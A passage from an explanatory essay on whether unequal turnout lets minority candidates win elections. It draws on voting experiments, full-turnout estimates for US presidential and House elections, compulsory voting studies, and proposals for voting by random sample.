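|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 100%; 38% | 70%; 63% |
| 50 cents | 39%; 27% | 19%; 52% |

The majority voted at a higher rate at both voting costs. The more popular colour won 91 percent of the time with a poll, compared with 74 percent without one. Total spending on voting was about the same with and without polls. Goeree and Großer's warning that accurate polls make elections more expensive and less reliable was therefore wrong for these voters.

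The actual majority in a group of nine sometimes differed from the expected one. The side with fewer actual supporters won 20 percent of the elections without a poll. With a perfect poll, it won 10 percent when voting cost 25 cents and 15 percent when voting cost 50 cents.

These groups are tiny compared with a real electorate. In *Costly Voting*, Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta (2020) ran elections of 30 and 300 voters with 1,200 online participants, who had to make a real effort to vote. In the one-sided 300-voter elections, the majority voted at a higher rate than the minority.

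This matters for the jury theorem because chance has much less influence in an electorate of 300 than in one of 30. Suppose that two thirds of the electorate favours A and that both sides vote at 30 percent. B then wins about 12 percent of the time in an electorate of 30, but less than once in 10,000 elections in an electorate of 300. If A's supporters vote at a higher rate than B's, B wins even less often.

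### Do people stay home when they expect an easy win?

A forecast of an easy win could hurt the leader if her supporters decide she doesn't need their votes, but it could also discourage her opponent's supporters. The pivotal-voter theory predicts that such a forecast lowers turnout on both sides.

To separate the two responses, Agranov and colleagues asked people to predict the number of votes for each colour before deciding whether to vote. In the three versions of the experiment, 46 to 62 percent voted when they expected a tie or a one-vote margin. Only 22 to 29 percent did when they expected to lose by two votes or more. But among people who expected to win by two votes or more, 50 to 55 percent voted in the last ten rounds, about the same share as in close races.

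Participants' predictions were fairly accurate when they saw a poll, so overconfidence doesn't explain this pattern. Agranov and colleagues also rule out risk aversion, regret and a wish to help the majority. The results are easier to explain if some people enjoy voting for the winner.

For each person, Agranov and colleagues estimated the smallest value of the pleasure of voting for the winner that best explained her choices. It was zero for more than 30 percent of them, who behaved roughly as the pivotal-voter theory predicts. A model with just two types of people, one that values voting for the winner at 11 cents and another at 50 cents, explains 78 percent of all choices. If a person of the second type is certain that her colour will win, voting is worth more to her than the 25 cents it costs, even if her vote can't affect the result.

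Some leaders' supporters do become complacent. In Großer and Schram's experiment, turnout fell on both sides as the difference in group size grew, but it fell more steeply in the minority. In Herrera and colleagues' winner-take-all elections with low voting costs, the majority's turnout fell more. When the split widened from five against four to seven against two, majority turnout dropped from 64 to 36 percent, while minority turnout dropped only from 62 to 49 percent. So a one-sided race helps the leader if it discourages her opponents more than it reassures her supporters.

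Polls may also affect some voters more than others. In half of Großer and Schram's electorates, six people stayed in the same groups throughout, while the other six changed groups at random. Polls raised turnout only among those who changed groups. The others voted about 40 percent of the time, with or without polls.

In another version of the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, people answered the poll themselves. Luxen's argument that voters have a reason to lie to pollsters applies here too, but few people lied about which colour they supported. Of those who said they would vote and then did, 6 percent voted for a different colour from the one they had named.

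They were much less reliable about whether they would vote. In the poll, 82 percent said they would, but fewer than half did. The poll still predicted the winner in 84 percent of the elections that did not end in a tie. Small leads in the poll tended to grow in the election, while leads of more than three votes tended to shrink.

Communication can also help the majority. Palfrey and Pogorelskiy (2017) let people exchange messages before a costly vote, either with everyone or only with their own party. This widened the majority's turnout advantage and made the majority more likely to win. Messages within a party increased total turnout, while public messages reduced it when the cost of voting was low.

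Evidence from real elections is harder to interpret. Agranov and colleagues cite Michael Herron's analysis of the 1992 US presidential election. Clinton's supporters were more likely to vote if they expected him to win, and Bush's supporters were less likely to vote if they expected Clinton to win. In a national survey from 2000, 65 percent of people who expected their candidate to win by a large margin still voted. Both results agree with the laboratory findings, but they don't show that expectations affected turnout. People who follow politics closely may be both more confident in their candidate and more likely to vote.

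### What people believe about their influence

In four of their seven sessions, Duffy and Tavits asked each person before every vote how likely she thought she was to decide the result, and paid up to 10 cents for accuracy. Winning was worth a dollar and voting cost 18 cents, so a person who cared only about money should have voted if she put this probability above 0.18.

On average, people put the probability that their vote would be decisive at 0.33, although they were decisive only about 15 percent of the time. The gap narrowed with experience. In one session, votes were decisive in only two rounds, both early, and by the end the average belief matched the frequency of decisive votes up to that point. In sessions where decisive votes were more common, beliefs stayed high.

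People who gave higher estimates were more likely to vote, but the relationship was loose. Of those whose estimate was above 0.18, 52 percent voted, compared with 40 percent of those below it. In a statistical model that controls for previous rounds, the probability of voting rises from 15 percent for someone sure her vote won't matter to 34 percent for someone sure it will.

These results support only part of Meir and Ghalme's account of voters who overrate their influence. People did overrate it, and their estimates affected what they did. But the estimates varied widely, with 0 and 0.5 the most common answers, whereas the main model gives everyone the same estimate. The overestimate was also much smaller than in the 60/40 example with a million people. (Groups of twenty leave less room for such an error, because a vote really does decide the result fairly often.)

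Evidence from real voters is another problem for the model. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) studied voters' beliefs about closeness before the 2010 and 2014 elections for US state governors. Voters overestimated the chance of a very close result, but poll information about how close the race was had very little connection with whether they voted.

If real voters hardly respond to the expected margin, large elections won't tend towards the near ties in Meir and Ghalme's model. Turnout on each side then depends mainly on the cost of voting and voters' sense of duty.

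However, Agranov and colleagues point out that this research did not account for which candidate each person favoured. A poll showing a wide lead might encourage the leader's supporters to vote and discourage the other side, so total turnout could stay the same even though the poll had changed who voted.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how easily subjects could learn what to do. Großer and Schram note that Levine and Palfrey's subjects faced the same split for fifty elections in a row, while the split in their own experiment changed often. Subjects in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues had only twenty elections and showed very little sign of learning.

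Whether everyone has the same voting cost may matter even more. If people have different private costs, each can follow a simple rule: vote when her cost is low enough. If everyone has the same cost, equilibrium usually requires people to vote at random, with exactly the probability that makes the others indifferent between voting and abstaining. In the perfect-poll elections with a 50-cent cost, for example, majority members would have to vote 19 percent of the time and minority members 39 percent. Nobody gains by choosing these probabilities over different ones, so it would be surprising if people found them.

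Pleasure in winning can explain why majorities vote more, but not why they didn't in Levine and Palfrey's experiments. Differences between the subjects are probably not the reason, since Levine and Palfrey ran their experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, as did Agranov and colleagues. Private costs may make the trade-off between money and a small chance of winning clearer, so that other motives matter less. No experiment has varied the cost scheme and the subjects' experience separately while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

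The size of the electorate matters because voters make mistakes. Levine and Palfrey found that turnout was lower than predicted in small electorates and higher than predicted in large ones. They explain both deviations with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when little is at stake. As Duffy and Tavits write it, a person whose voting cost is c and who puts her chance of deciding the result at P votes with probability

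$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(c-P)}}$$

where λ measures how carefully she responds to the payoffs. Levine and Palfrey estimated it at about 7.

In a very large electorate, P is practically zero on both sides. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.55, the formula gives a turnout of about 17 percent, however large the electorate becomes. Both sides vote at this rate, so the majority wins. The underdog effect disappears because it depends on differences in P, which are now too small to notice. Even a slight pleasure in voting for the winner could then raise the majority's turnout above the minority's, as in the 300-voter elections.

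### What the turnout rates mean for an upset

The competing patterns lead to very different results even in a small electorate. Here is the minority's chance of winning in a group of nine that is split 6–3, if people vote independently at the given rates and a tie counts as half a win:

| Turnout pattern | Minority turnout | Majority turnout | Minority's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
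| Equal partial turnout | 41% | 41% | 22% |
| Observed by Levine and Palfrey | 44% | 40% | 25% |
| Predicted with a perfect poll and a 50-cent cost | 39% | 19% | 52% |
| Observed with a perfect poll and a 50-cent cost | 27% | 52% | 7% |

Under the theory, the minority would win about half the time with a perfect poll, but at the turnout rates that Agranov and colleagues observed, it wins about one time in fourteen.

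In larger electorates, neither of the observed patterns gives the minority a realistic chance. If 600 people favour A, 300 favour B, and each side votes at its rate in Levine and Palfrey's 6–3 elections, A leads by about 109 votes on average, more than seven standard deviations above a tie. B would win only if his supporters voted at more than twice the rate of A's, but in those elections the minority's rate was only 1.09 times the majority's.

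In the nine-voter winner-take-all elections, the minority's turnout advantage was largest in the 7–2 split with low voting costs, where the minority voted at 1.36 times the majority's rate. It would have needed 3.5 times the majority's rate to tie. But all these experiments gave both sides the same prize and the same range of costs, so they did not test whether a minority can win a large election because its supporters find voting easier or care more about the result.

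## Have real elections turned on who stayed home?

Unequal turnout has probably decided a few close elections. The Republican George W. Bush narrowly won the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, and several studies estimate that he would have lost one or both if everyone had voted. But these estimates depend heavily on how researchers infer non-voters' preferences. Non-voters also don't always favor the loser. In 2024, they leaned slightly towards the winner.

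### What the records leave out

To compute a turnout ratio, we need to know how many of each candidate's supporters stayed home, but no official record contains this. US states publish lists of who voted, called voter files, but these don't show whom people voted for, because the ballot is secret, or whom nonvoters preferred.

Surveys are an imperfect guide to who stayed home, because too many respondents say they voted. Brunell and DiNardo (2004), in *A Propensity Score Reweighting Approach to Estimating the Partisan Effects*, report that 64.5 percent of respondents in a large US survey said they had voted in 2000, when actual turnout was 49.3 percent. Martinez and Gill (2006), in *Does Turnout Decline Matter?*, used a Canadian election survey with the same problem. Outside Quebec, 46 percent of adults didn't vote in 1997, but only 20 percent of the sample said they had abstained. Part of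 the gap arises because people who answer surveys are also more likely to vote.

Asking non-voters whom they would have chosen has another weakness. Grofman, Owen and Collet report in *Rethinking Partisan Effects of Higher Turnout* that the political scientist Ruy Teixeira found non-voters especially likely to swing towards whoever seems to be winning.

Many researchers therefore ignore what non-voters say and look at similar people who did vote. Brunell and DiNardo illustrate this with an invented electorate in which 80 percent of people are poor and 20 percent are rich. Twenty percent of the poor vote, and three quarters of those voters choose the Democrat. Ninety percent of the rich vote, and 89 percent of those voters choose the Republican. The Republican wins with 59 percent of the ballots. To estimate the result at full turnout, we weight each ballot by one over the turnout rate of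 the voter's group, so a poor person's ballot counts 5 times and a rich person's 1.1 times. The Democrat then gets 62 percent. The Democrat's supporters voted at 0.42 times the rate of the Republican's, well below the critical ratio of 0.61.

The method assumes that poor non-voters have the same preferences as poor voters. Nobody can check this directly, and the assumption is wrong if, say, the poor people who stay home are the ones who like neither party.

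Brunell and DiNardo simulated full turnout in the 13 presidential elections from 1952 to 2000, using traits such as age, schooling and income. Full turnout would have helped the Democrat every time, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. They think it might have changed the winner in only two elections, 1980 and 2000. The case for 1980 is weak, since the simulated result is 45.5 to 45.3 percent with a standard error of about three points.

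### Separating preferences from costs in 2004

*Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, by the economists Kei Kawai, Yuta Toyama and Yasutora Watanabe, makes one of the strongest claims that abstention changed a result. It studies Bush's 2004 victory over the Democrat John Kerry using county results, so it doesn't rely on people to report their vote accurately.

Low turnout in a county may mean that people find voting difficult or that they don't care who wins, and county results alone don't show which. Kawai and colleagues separate the two explanations by using a difference between voting and shopping. Unlike a shopper, who can go without a product, someone who doesn't vote still gets one of the two candidates, so only the difference between the candidates matters to her.

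Let b be how much more a person wants the Republican to win than the Democrat (a negative number if she prefers the Democrat), P her sense of how much her vote matters, and c the cost of voting minus any satisfaction from doing her duty. Staying home is worth zero, and the two ways of voting are worth

$$U_R=P\,b-c,\qquad U_D=-P\,b-c$$

Adding the two gives −2c, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2Pb. So we can roughly infer the cost of voting from turnout, and preferences from the margin between the candidates.

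Suppose that 24 percent of eligible people in a county vote Democratic, 37 percent vote Republican and 39 percent stay home, which is close to the average in the data. Suppose also that everyone has the same voting cost and that preferences follow a bell curve. The Democratic voters are the bottom 24 percent of the curve, below −0.71 standard deviations, and the Republican voters are the top 37 percent, above 0.33. The people in between don't care enough to vote. Because the cost is the same on both sides, the point of indifference is halfway between the two cut-offs, at −0.19. About 43 percent of eligible people are below that point and prefer the Democrat.

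Turnout in this county is then 56 percent among the Democrat's supporters and 64 percent among the Republican's, although voting is equally easy for both. If preferences follow a bell curve, the less popular side always has a smaller share of people with strong feelings, so it votes at a lower rate. This is the opposite of the underdog effect. It also means that, within any group of otherwise similar people, the minority can't feel more strongly than the majority, as it can in Krishna and Morgan's model. In a county that leans Democratic, the same assumption implies lower turnout among the Republican's supporters.

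The full study covers 2,909 counties in forty states and allows voting costs, preferences and the sense of influence to vary with people's characteristics. Young, low-income and minority citizens are under-represented among voters and tend to prefer Democrats. Less-educated and religious citizens are also under-represented but don't share this preference.

Overall, Kawai and colleagues estimate that 55.7 percent of people who preferred the Democrat voted, compared with 64.5 percent of those who preferred the Republican, a turnout ratio of 0.86. At full turnout Kerry would have had 51.9 percent of the two-party vote in these states, so the critical ratio is 0.93. His actual share was 48.2 percent.

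The Electoral College chooses US presidents, and nearly every state gives all of its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. Full turnout would have given Kerry nine more states, including Florida and Ohio, and raised his total in the forty states from 208 electors to 310, with 270 needed to win. Kawai and colleagues put the probability that he would have passed 270 at 88 percent if all the states they left out had gone to Bush, and at 96 percent if those states had voted as they really did. Four of the nine states were close to even, but Kerry would have had 272 electors without them.

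These probabilities reflect only the statistical uncertainty within the model, and some of its estimates are hard to believe. It estimates that 25-year-olds' share of voters was 0.37 times their share of the electorate, and that the ratio for 75-year-olds was 1.65. With an overall turnout of 60 percent, about 22 percent of 25-year-olds and nearly all 75-year-olds would have voted. In 2024, people under 30 made up 15 percent of voters and 20 percent of eligible citizens, a ratio of 0.75, according to survey data that researchers checked against voter files. If the model exaggerates the age gap in turnout, it probably also exaggerates Kerry's gain, because it estimates that 60 percent of 25-year-olds but only 36 percent of 75-year-olds preferred Democrats.

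The study's estimates of P are useful even if its full-turnout result is wrong. People's sense of influence was highest in contested states such as Ohio and Wisconsin, but it never differed by more than a factor of three between any two states. The true chance of being pivotal varies far more.

### Smaller estimates for the same elections

In *If Everyone Had Voted, Would Bubba and Dubya Have Won?*, Sides, Schickler and Citrin (2008) used exit polls from every state to estimate how each demographic group voted, then applied those estimates to non-voters in a large census survey. In the median state, non-voters in 2004 were only 2.2 points more Democratic than voters. Kawai and colleagues' figures imply a difference of about nine points.

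Even the smaller difference might have been enough to elect Kerry. In their preferred simulation, Sides and colleagues find that he wins Ohio with 50.4 percent of the vote, which gives him the presidency. They also find that Al Gore, the Democratic candidate in 2000, beats Bush by 299 electoral votes to 239.

This simulation adds the estimated difference between voters and non-voters to each state's actual result. Sides and colleagues also tried using the predicted vote of non-voters directly, and in that version Bush wins both elections, 270 to 267 in 2000 and 310 to 228 in 2004. They have good reason to prefer the first version, because errors in the exit polls largely cancel out when voters are compared with non-voters. But the result depends on this technical choice, so it is not firm evidence of an upset.

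The Democratic advantage among non-voters has also varied over time. Gill and Martinez (2005), in *The Effects of Turnout on Partisan Outcomes in U.S. Presidential Elections 1960-2000*, simulated different levels of turnout and found that higher turnout would have helped the Democrat throughout the period, but only barely by 2000. They link the decline to the weakening connection between social class and party. Martinez and Gill estimate that in Canada's 1997 election, where that connection was also weak, higher turnout would have hurt the governing Liberals in Quebec and helped them slightly elsewhere.

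Other researchers have looked for a relationship between total turnout and election results. Nagel and McNulty (1996) examined elections for governor and the US Senate since 1928. Outside the South, higher turnout helped Democrats until 1964, but from 1965 on the overall relationship was insignificant. Shaw and Petrocik, in *The turnout myth*, found no consistent relationship in more than 50 years of national and state elections.

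These findings don't rule out upsets, since turnout can rise without becoming more even. What draws people to the polls can also change how they vote. Martinez and Hill describe how both parties' campaigns brought out millions more voters in 2004. Turnout was about five points higher than in 2000, yet Bush won the national popular vote, which he had lost in 2000.

Rain on election day offers a cleaner test, because it keeps people at home without changing which candidate they prefer. In *Estimating the Electoral Effects of Voter Turnout*, Hansford and Gomez (2010) used rain to study presidential elections from 1948 to 2000. They found that higher turnout helped Democrats, but also hurt the party in power and made results less predictable. However, this method only captures people who would have voted in better weather, and habitual non-voters may have different preferences.

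### Half a billion turnout records

The newest study of this kind is much larger and reaches the most dramatic conclusion. *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias* (Berry, Cox and Haile, 2026) combines the turnout records of nearly all registered US voters with local results from the 2016, 2018 and 2020 House elections, for a total of more than 500 million observations. Its model resembles that of Kawai and colleagues, but it lets unobserved differences between individuals affect both preferences and voting costs.

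People with high voting costs tended to prefer Democrats. If every registered voter had voted, Republicans would have won far fewer of the 435 seats:

| Year | Republican seats won | Estimate if all registered voters had voted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 241 | 196 | 162–220 |
| 2018 | 200 | 76 | 51–107 |
| 2020 | 213 | 155 | 140–167 |

A majority requires 218 seats, so these estimates imply that uneven turnout gave Republicans control of the House in 2016.

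Berry and colleagues also estimate preferences in individual districts. In Texas's 23rd district, the Republican won in 2018 with 50.4 percent of the vote, although only 35.2 percent of registered voters preferred him. The Democrat's supporters must therefore have voted at 0.53 times the rate of the Republican's, just below the critical ratio of 0.54.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. As Berry and colleagues point out, removing all voting costs takes the model far outside the data, and candidates would presumably campaign differently if everyone voted. More than half of the estimated link between costs and preferences (57 percent) comes from personal traits missing from the data. The model infers these traits from voting patterns, because nobody observes what a non-voter wants.

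Other evidence points to much smaller differences. The political science site Good Authority describes work by Goidel, Moreira and Armstrong on the 15 percent of non-voters who were most likely to have voted. In 2010 they were 7.2 points more likely than voters to identify as Democrats, but in 2018 and 2020 they were slightly less likely to do so. Berry and colleagues find that people on the edge of voting strongly preferred Democrats in those same years. Party identification is not the same as a vote, especially for independents, but it is hard to see how both could be right about the size of the gap.

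Their estimates for smaller changes are more credible because they stay closer to the data. If every state had made voting at least as difficult as it is in the strictest tenth of states, Republicans would have gained 24 seats in 2018 and 18 in 2020, enough for a majority both times. Easier rules would have given Democrats only seven more seats in each year. States where voting rules affect the most seats already tend to have permissive rules.

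### Non-voters in 2020 and 2024

We have direct answers from non-voters in the 2024 presidential election, and a better record of who they were. Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, surveyed US adults for the Pew Research Center and looked them up in three commercial voter files. They counted people as voters only if they said they had voted and at least one file confirmed it.

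Among eligible people who didn't vote in 2024, 44 percent would have chosen the Republican Donald Trump and 40 percent the Democrat Kamala Harris. Trump won the popular vote by 49.7 to 48.2 percent. OPB's *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had voted* (2025) reports Pew's estimate that he would have won it by 48 to 45 percent with full turnout. In 2020, non-voters preferred the Democrat Joe Biden to Trump by 46 to 35 percent.

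Combining these figures with the official results and turnout gives a rough turnout rate for each side. In 2024 turnout was 64 percent overall, about 67 percent among people who preferred Trump and 68 percent among those who preferred Harris. In 2020 it was about 68 percent among Biden's supporters and 72 percent among Trump's. The turnout ratio below compares supporters of the candidate with more support in the whole electorate to supporters of the other one:

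| Election | More popular candidate | Turnout ratio | Critical ratio | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President 2004, forty states (Kawai and colleagues) | Kerry | 0.86 | 0.93 | Bush |
| Texas 23rd district 2018, registered voters (Berry and colleagues) | The Democrat | 0.53 | 0.54 | The Republican |
| President 2020 (from Pew's survey) | Biden | 0.95 | 0.86 | Biden |
| President 2024 (from Pew's survey) | Trump | 0.98 | 0.95 | Trump |

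In all four elections, the more popular candidate's supporters voted at a lower rate. The two upsets come from models used to infer what non-voters wanted, while the surveys of non-voters show no upset.

Trump's four-point lead among non-voters in 2024 could be due to chance, because the sample was small. According to ABC17 News, Pew surveyed 8,942 adults, of whom 7,100 were confirmed voters, which leaves at most about 1,800 non-voters. Some non-voters may also have named Trump because he had just won. But for Harris to win the popular vote at full turnout, non-voters would have had to prefer her by almost three points, so the survey would have to be wrong by nearly seven points.

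A second survey found the same 44 to 40 split. Caroline Soler and Brian Schaffner use it in *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (Good Authority, 2025) to estimate that full turnout would have widened Trump's lead from 1.5 to 2.6 points without changing the winner in any of the six most decisive swing states. The Democratic lead among non-voters had been 20 points in 2012, 7 in 2016 and 5 in 2020. About 80 percent of non-voters have no college degree, and these non-voters went from favouring the Democrat by 20 points in 2012 to favouring Trump by 7. Even in 2024, non-voters who expressed a preference favoured Democratic candidates for Congress by two points.

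One can still argue that Harris lost because Democrats stayed home. Hartig and colleagues found that 15 percent of Biden's 2020 voters didn't vote in 2024, compared with 11 percent of Trump's. Biden had 81 million votes in 2020 and Trump 74 million, so Biden's missing voters outnumbered Trump's by roughly four million. If all of these people had voted as they did in 2020, Harris would have won the popular vote, which she lost by 2.3 million. But that assumes none of them had changed their minds, and it leaves out everyone who voted in neither election.

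The same arithmetic applies to the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union. Younger people were more likely to favour remaining and less likely to vote, so many people suspected that abstention had decided the result. Leave won with 51.9 percent of the vote on a turnout of 72 percent. Remain would have had majority support in the whole electorate only if non-voters had favoured it by about 55 to 45. Young people's low turnout doesn't show that non-voters leaned that far towards Remain, since many older people stayed home too.

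### Upsets with other causes

A candidate can also win the national popular vote but lose in the Electoral College, as Al Gore did in 2000 and Hillary Clinton did in 2016. The same ballots would have elected both of them if counted as a single national total, so unequal turnout isn't needed to explain either result.

Abstention may have been a second cause in 2000. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by a few hundred votes. Sides and colleagues estimate that non-voters there were 2.8 points more Democratic than voters, enough to have given Gore the state at full turnout. Either a national count or full turnout in Florida could have made him president. In 2004 Bush won the popular vote too, so if most citizens preferred his opponent that year, abstention must be the reason he won.

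District boundaries have a similar effect in the House. Berry and colleagues estimate that if the vote had been evenly split within every state, Republicans would have won an average of 54.5 percent of the seats in the three elections. This advantage is separate from the effect of turnout, although both helped Republicans overall.

Turnout can also hide the effect of district boundaries. A common measure of unfair districts compares how many votes each party wastes, either on losing candidates or on winners who didn't need them. Kawai and colleagues give an example in which a party with 55 percent support wins eight of ten districts. When everyone votes, the gap in wasted votes is 20 percent of all votes, a sign of heavy bias. Now suppose many people stay home in one-sided districts, including all of the losing party's supporters in three of them. The same party still wins those eight districts,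 but the gap falls to about 5 percent because nonvoters don't waste votes.

A surprising result may also just mean the polls were wrong. Pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote, and if they overestimate turnout among A's supporters, B's victory will look like an upset even if most of the electorate preferred B all along. Polls can also miss people who don't answer them, as Meng found for Trump's supporters in 2016, even though those people may well have voted.

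## Would compulsory voting or a random sample of voters restore the theorem?

The minority candidate can win a large election only if many people stay home, so the most direct remedy is to make everyone vote. Another is to choose far fewer people at random and make sure that nearly all of them vote.

Compulsory voting comes close to restoring the theorem if the better candidate is the one most people prefer. If one candidate is objectively better, the result also depends on how well reluctant voters choose. A random sample of a few thousand people can do almost as well at a fraction of the cost, if its members must vote. Making voting easier is a less reliable remedy, and minimum-turnout rules can create the unequal turnout they are supposed to prevent.

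### How much turnout is enough?

People can still abstain under a compulsory voting law. Australia introduced one for federal elections in 1924, after turnout had dropped below 60 percent. When Krasa and Polborn described the law in 2009, an Australian who stayed home had to pay a 15-dollar fine or write a letter with an excuse. That was enough to raise turnout above 90 percent.

At 90 percent turnout, a candidate with more than 55 percent support is safe in a large election if all ballots are valid. If one ballot in twenty is invalid, only 85.5 percent of the electorate casts a valid vote, and the candidate needs about 57 percent support to be safe.

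The minority candidate can still win a closer race. With 52 percent support, A loses if 86 percent of her supporters vote and 95 percent of B's do.

### What happened where voting became compulsory

Before Australia's states made voting compulsory, wealthy citizens voted at much higher rates than working-class ones. The states adopted the laws at different times, so Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, could compare states that had just adopted them with states that hadn't. Fowler found that the laws raised turnout by 24 percentage points and that the Labor Party's shares of votes and seats rose by 7 to 10 points.

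If turnout rose from 65 to 89 percent, the new voters cast 27 percent of the ballots. To raise Labor's overall share by 7 to 10 points, they must have voted Labor at a rate 26 to 37 points higher than existing voters did, assuming nobody else changed sides. A gap that large is plausible in a country where politics divided so strongly along class lines, and it means a party with majority support could easily have lost under voluntary voting.

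Austria's experience was quite different. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) studies state and national elections from 1949 to 2010. Austria's nine states introduced and abolished compulsory voting at different times and for different types of election. The study compares changes in states that altered their rules with changes in states that did not.

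Compulsory voting raised turnout from roughly 80 to 90 percent, although the authorities almost never collected fines. It didn't significantly change the vote shares of left-wing and right-wing parties, the winner's margin, or the amount or composition of state spending. The share of invalid ballots rose by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 3 of every ten people whom the law brought to the polls cast an invalid ballot.

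Survey data suggest an explanation. The law seems to have had the largest effect on people with no party affiliation, little interest in politics and little information about it. If these people have no strong leaning on average, adding them shouldn't change much.

But Austria is a weak test because turnout was already high. The new voters cast only about one ballot in nine. Even if they had been 10 points more left-wing than the other voters, the left's share would have risen by only 1.1 points. We therefore can't infer much from the Austrian result about countries where half the electorate stays home.

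Results in Switzerland are closer to the Australian ones. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid studied the canton of Vaud, which for a time fined people who didn't vote. They found that compulsory voting increased support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points.

### Do reluctant voters choose badly?

The Australian and Swiss results suggest that compulsory voting can correct an error if the better candidate is the one most people prefer. But if one candidate is objectively better, whatever most people prefer, a change in the result may be an improvement or a mistake.

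*Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* argues that forcing uninterested people to vote increases the proportion of random votes, which makes the less popular candidate more likely to win. This effect is real but serious only in small electorates. Suppose 101 people vote voluntarily and each is right with probability 0.55, so A wins with a probability of about 0.84. If a law adds 900 people who choose at random, A's expected lead is still about 10 votes, but its standard deviation grows from 10 to 32 votes, and her chance of winning falls to about 0.63. With a thousand times as many people of each kind, A's expected lead would be about 10,100 votes with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the random votes would do no noticeable harm.

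Errors that all favor the same candidate are more dangerous. If 5 percent of voters tick whichever name comes first on the ballot and that name is B's, A needs about 52.6 percent of the remaining votes. Or suppose 70 percent of citizens vote willingly and are right with probability 0.55, while the reluctant 30 percent believe a false story and are right with probability 0.35. Voluntary voting elects A with 55 percent of the vote, but full turnout gives her only 49 percent, so B wins. On the preference reading, B's victory would be the correct result, since most people now prefer him.

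People might also learn more once they have to vote. The evidence Hoffman and colleagues cite is mixed. Victoria Shineman found that exposure to compulsory voting made Austrians better informed. A study of Brazilian students, for whom voting becomes compulsory at 18, found that the obligation raised turnout but not political knowledge.

### Is voluntary turnout too high or too low?

Even if compulsory voting elects the right candidate, it may not be worth everyone's trouble. Tilman Börgers argued in 2004 that when the two sides are evenly matched, too many people vote even when voting is voluntary.

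To see why, suppose one more supporter of A votes. If the other votes are tied, her vote raises A's chance of winning from one half to one. She gains, while the other voters' gains and losses cancel because each side has the same number of voters. If A is one vote behind, her vote creates a tie and raises A's chance from zero to one half. She gains the same amount as before, but the other voters include one more supporter of B than of A, so together they lose exactly as much as she gains. Those who stay home are evenly split on average, so their gains and losses also cancel.

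In a large, even race, a tie and a one-vote deficit are about equally likely. The total benefit of a voter's ballot is therefore only about half of her own benefit, so she may vote even when the cost is greater than the total benefit.

This changes when most of the people who stay home favour A. Krasa and Polborn point out that a pivotal vote for A then benefits many more non-voters than it harms. If two thirds of a million people favour A and hardly anyone votes, the non-voters include about 333,000 more supporters of A than of B, and their interests far outweigh the harm to one other voter. A pivotal vote for B does equally great harm, but a policy that encourages everyone to vote brings out more of A's supporters because there are more of them.

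A small fine for not voting can be enough. In the earlier example with voting costs from 0.01 to 1, A wins with probability only 0.82 in an electorate of a million. Suppose the government fines non-voters 0.011 times the value of winning. About 1,000 people have a voting cost below 0.011, and they all vote. A then leads by more than 300 votes on average, about eleven standard deviations, and is practically certain to win. Krasa and Polborn prove that the best fine approaches the lowest voting cost as the electorate grows.

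But this solution works only if both sides face the same costs, so it doesn't help with the turnout gaps that most endanger the majority. In another of their examples, voting costs range from 0.010 to 0.020 on one side and from 0.015 to 0.025 on the other. Each candidate's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. A fine of 0.015 brings out half of the low-cost side and nobody from the high-cost side, so the low-cost side wins even if it is the minority. The high-cost side has no chance of winning until the fine reaches about 0.0217. The best fine is about 0.0248, which brings out everyone on the low-cost side and 98 percent of the high-cost side. So when one side finds voting harder, a fine that is too low can be worse than none, and the best policy may be close to compulsory voting.

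Voters who share a goal also have reason to want higher turnout, because each vote adds information. Ghosal and Lockwood show that in such elections a small increase in average participation benefits everyone, and that compulsory voting can be better for everyone than voluntary voting. (Krishna and Morgan's case for voluntary voting is strongest in large electorates, where the right candidate wins either way.)

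### Drawing a small random sample

A random sample has the same expected support for A as the whole electorate, but this does not help if supporters of the two candidates in the sample stay home at different rates. Ghalme and Meir propose drawing so few voters that each of them thinks their vote matters.

They again use the estimate 1/(m√n). If ε is the expected margin at full turnout, everyone in a sample of n people puts her chance of being pivotal at 1 if

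$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}\ge 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\le\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Since no effective voting cost is higher than 1, everyone in a sample of this size votes.

The same condition determines how reliable the sample is. A's expected lead is εn votes, and the standard deviation of the lead is about √n when ε is small. At the largest permitted sample size, both equal 1/ε, so A's expected lead is one standard deviation and A wins with probability about 0.84.

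With ε = 0.1, A has 55 percent support, and the sample can have at most 100 people, or 99 to rule out ties. With 99 people, A's expected lead and its standard deviation are both 9.9 votes, so her chance of winning is 0.84, whether the electorate has a thousand people or a hundred million.

A second round can improve on this. Suppose that the first round decides the election only if the winner's margin is at least 5 percent, which means 52 votes to 47 or better. Otherwise, a new sample of 399 people decides by simple majority. Here is what happens if everyone in both samples votes:

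| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins in the first round | 0.72 |
| B wins in the first round | 0.08 |
| There is a second round | 0.20 |
| A wins the second round, if there is one | 0.98 |
| A wins overall | 0.92 |

Everyone in the second sample votes only if the close first round leads them to expect a close second one. If they still expected a margin of 10 percent, they would put their chance of being pivotal at one half, and those with higher voting costs would stay home. The turnout gap could then return.

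The proposal also depends on people overestimating their chance of deciding the result. In a sample of 99 people with a 10 percent margin, the true chance that the other 98 are tied is about 5 percent. If people knew this, many would stay home. Ghalme and Meir acknowledge that when people judge their chances correctly, only a sample of one person guarantees full turnout.

Organisers also have to know the margin in advance to choose the sample size. If they expect 10 percent and A's real lead is 2 percent, their sample of 99 picks her with a probability of only 0.58. A poll good enough to measure the margin would usually reveal the majority's favourite as well.

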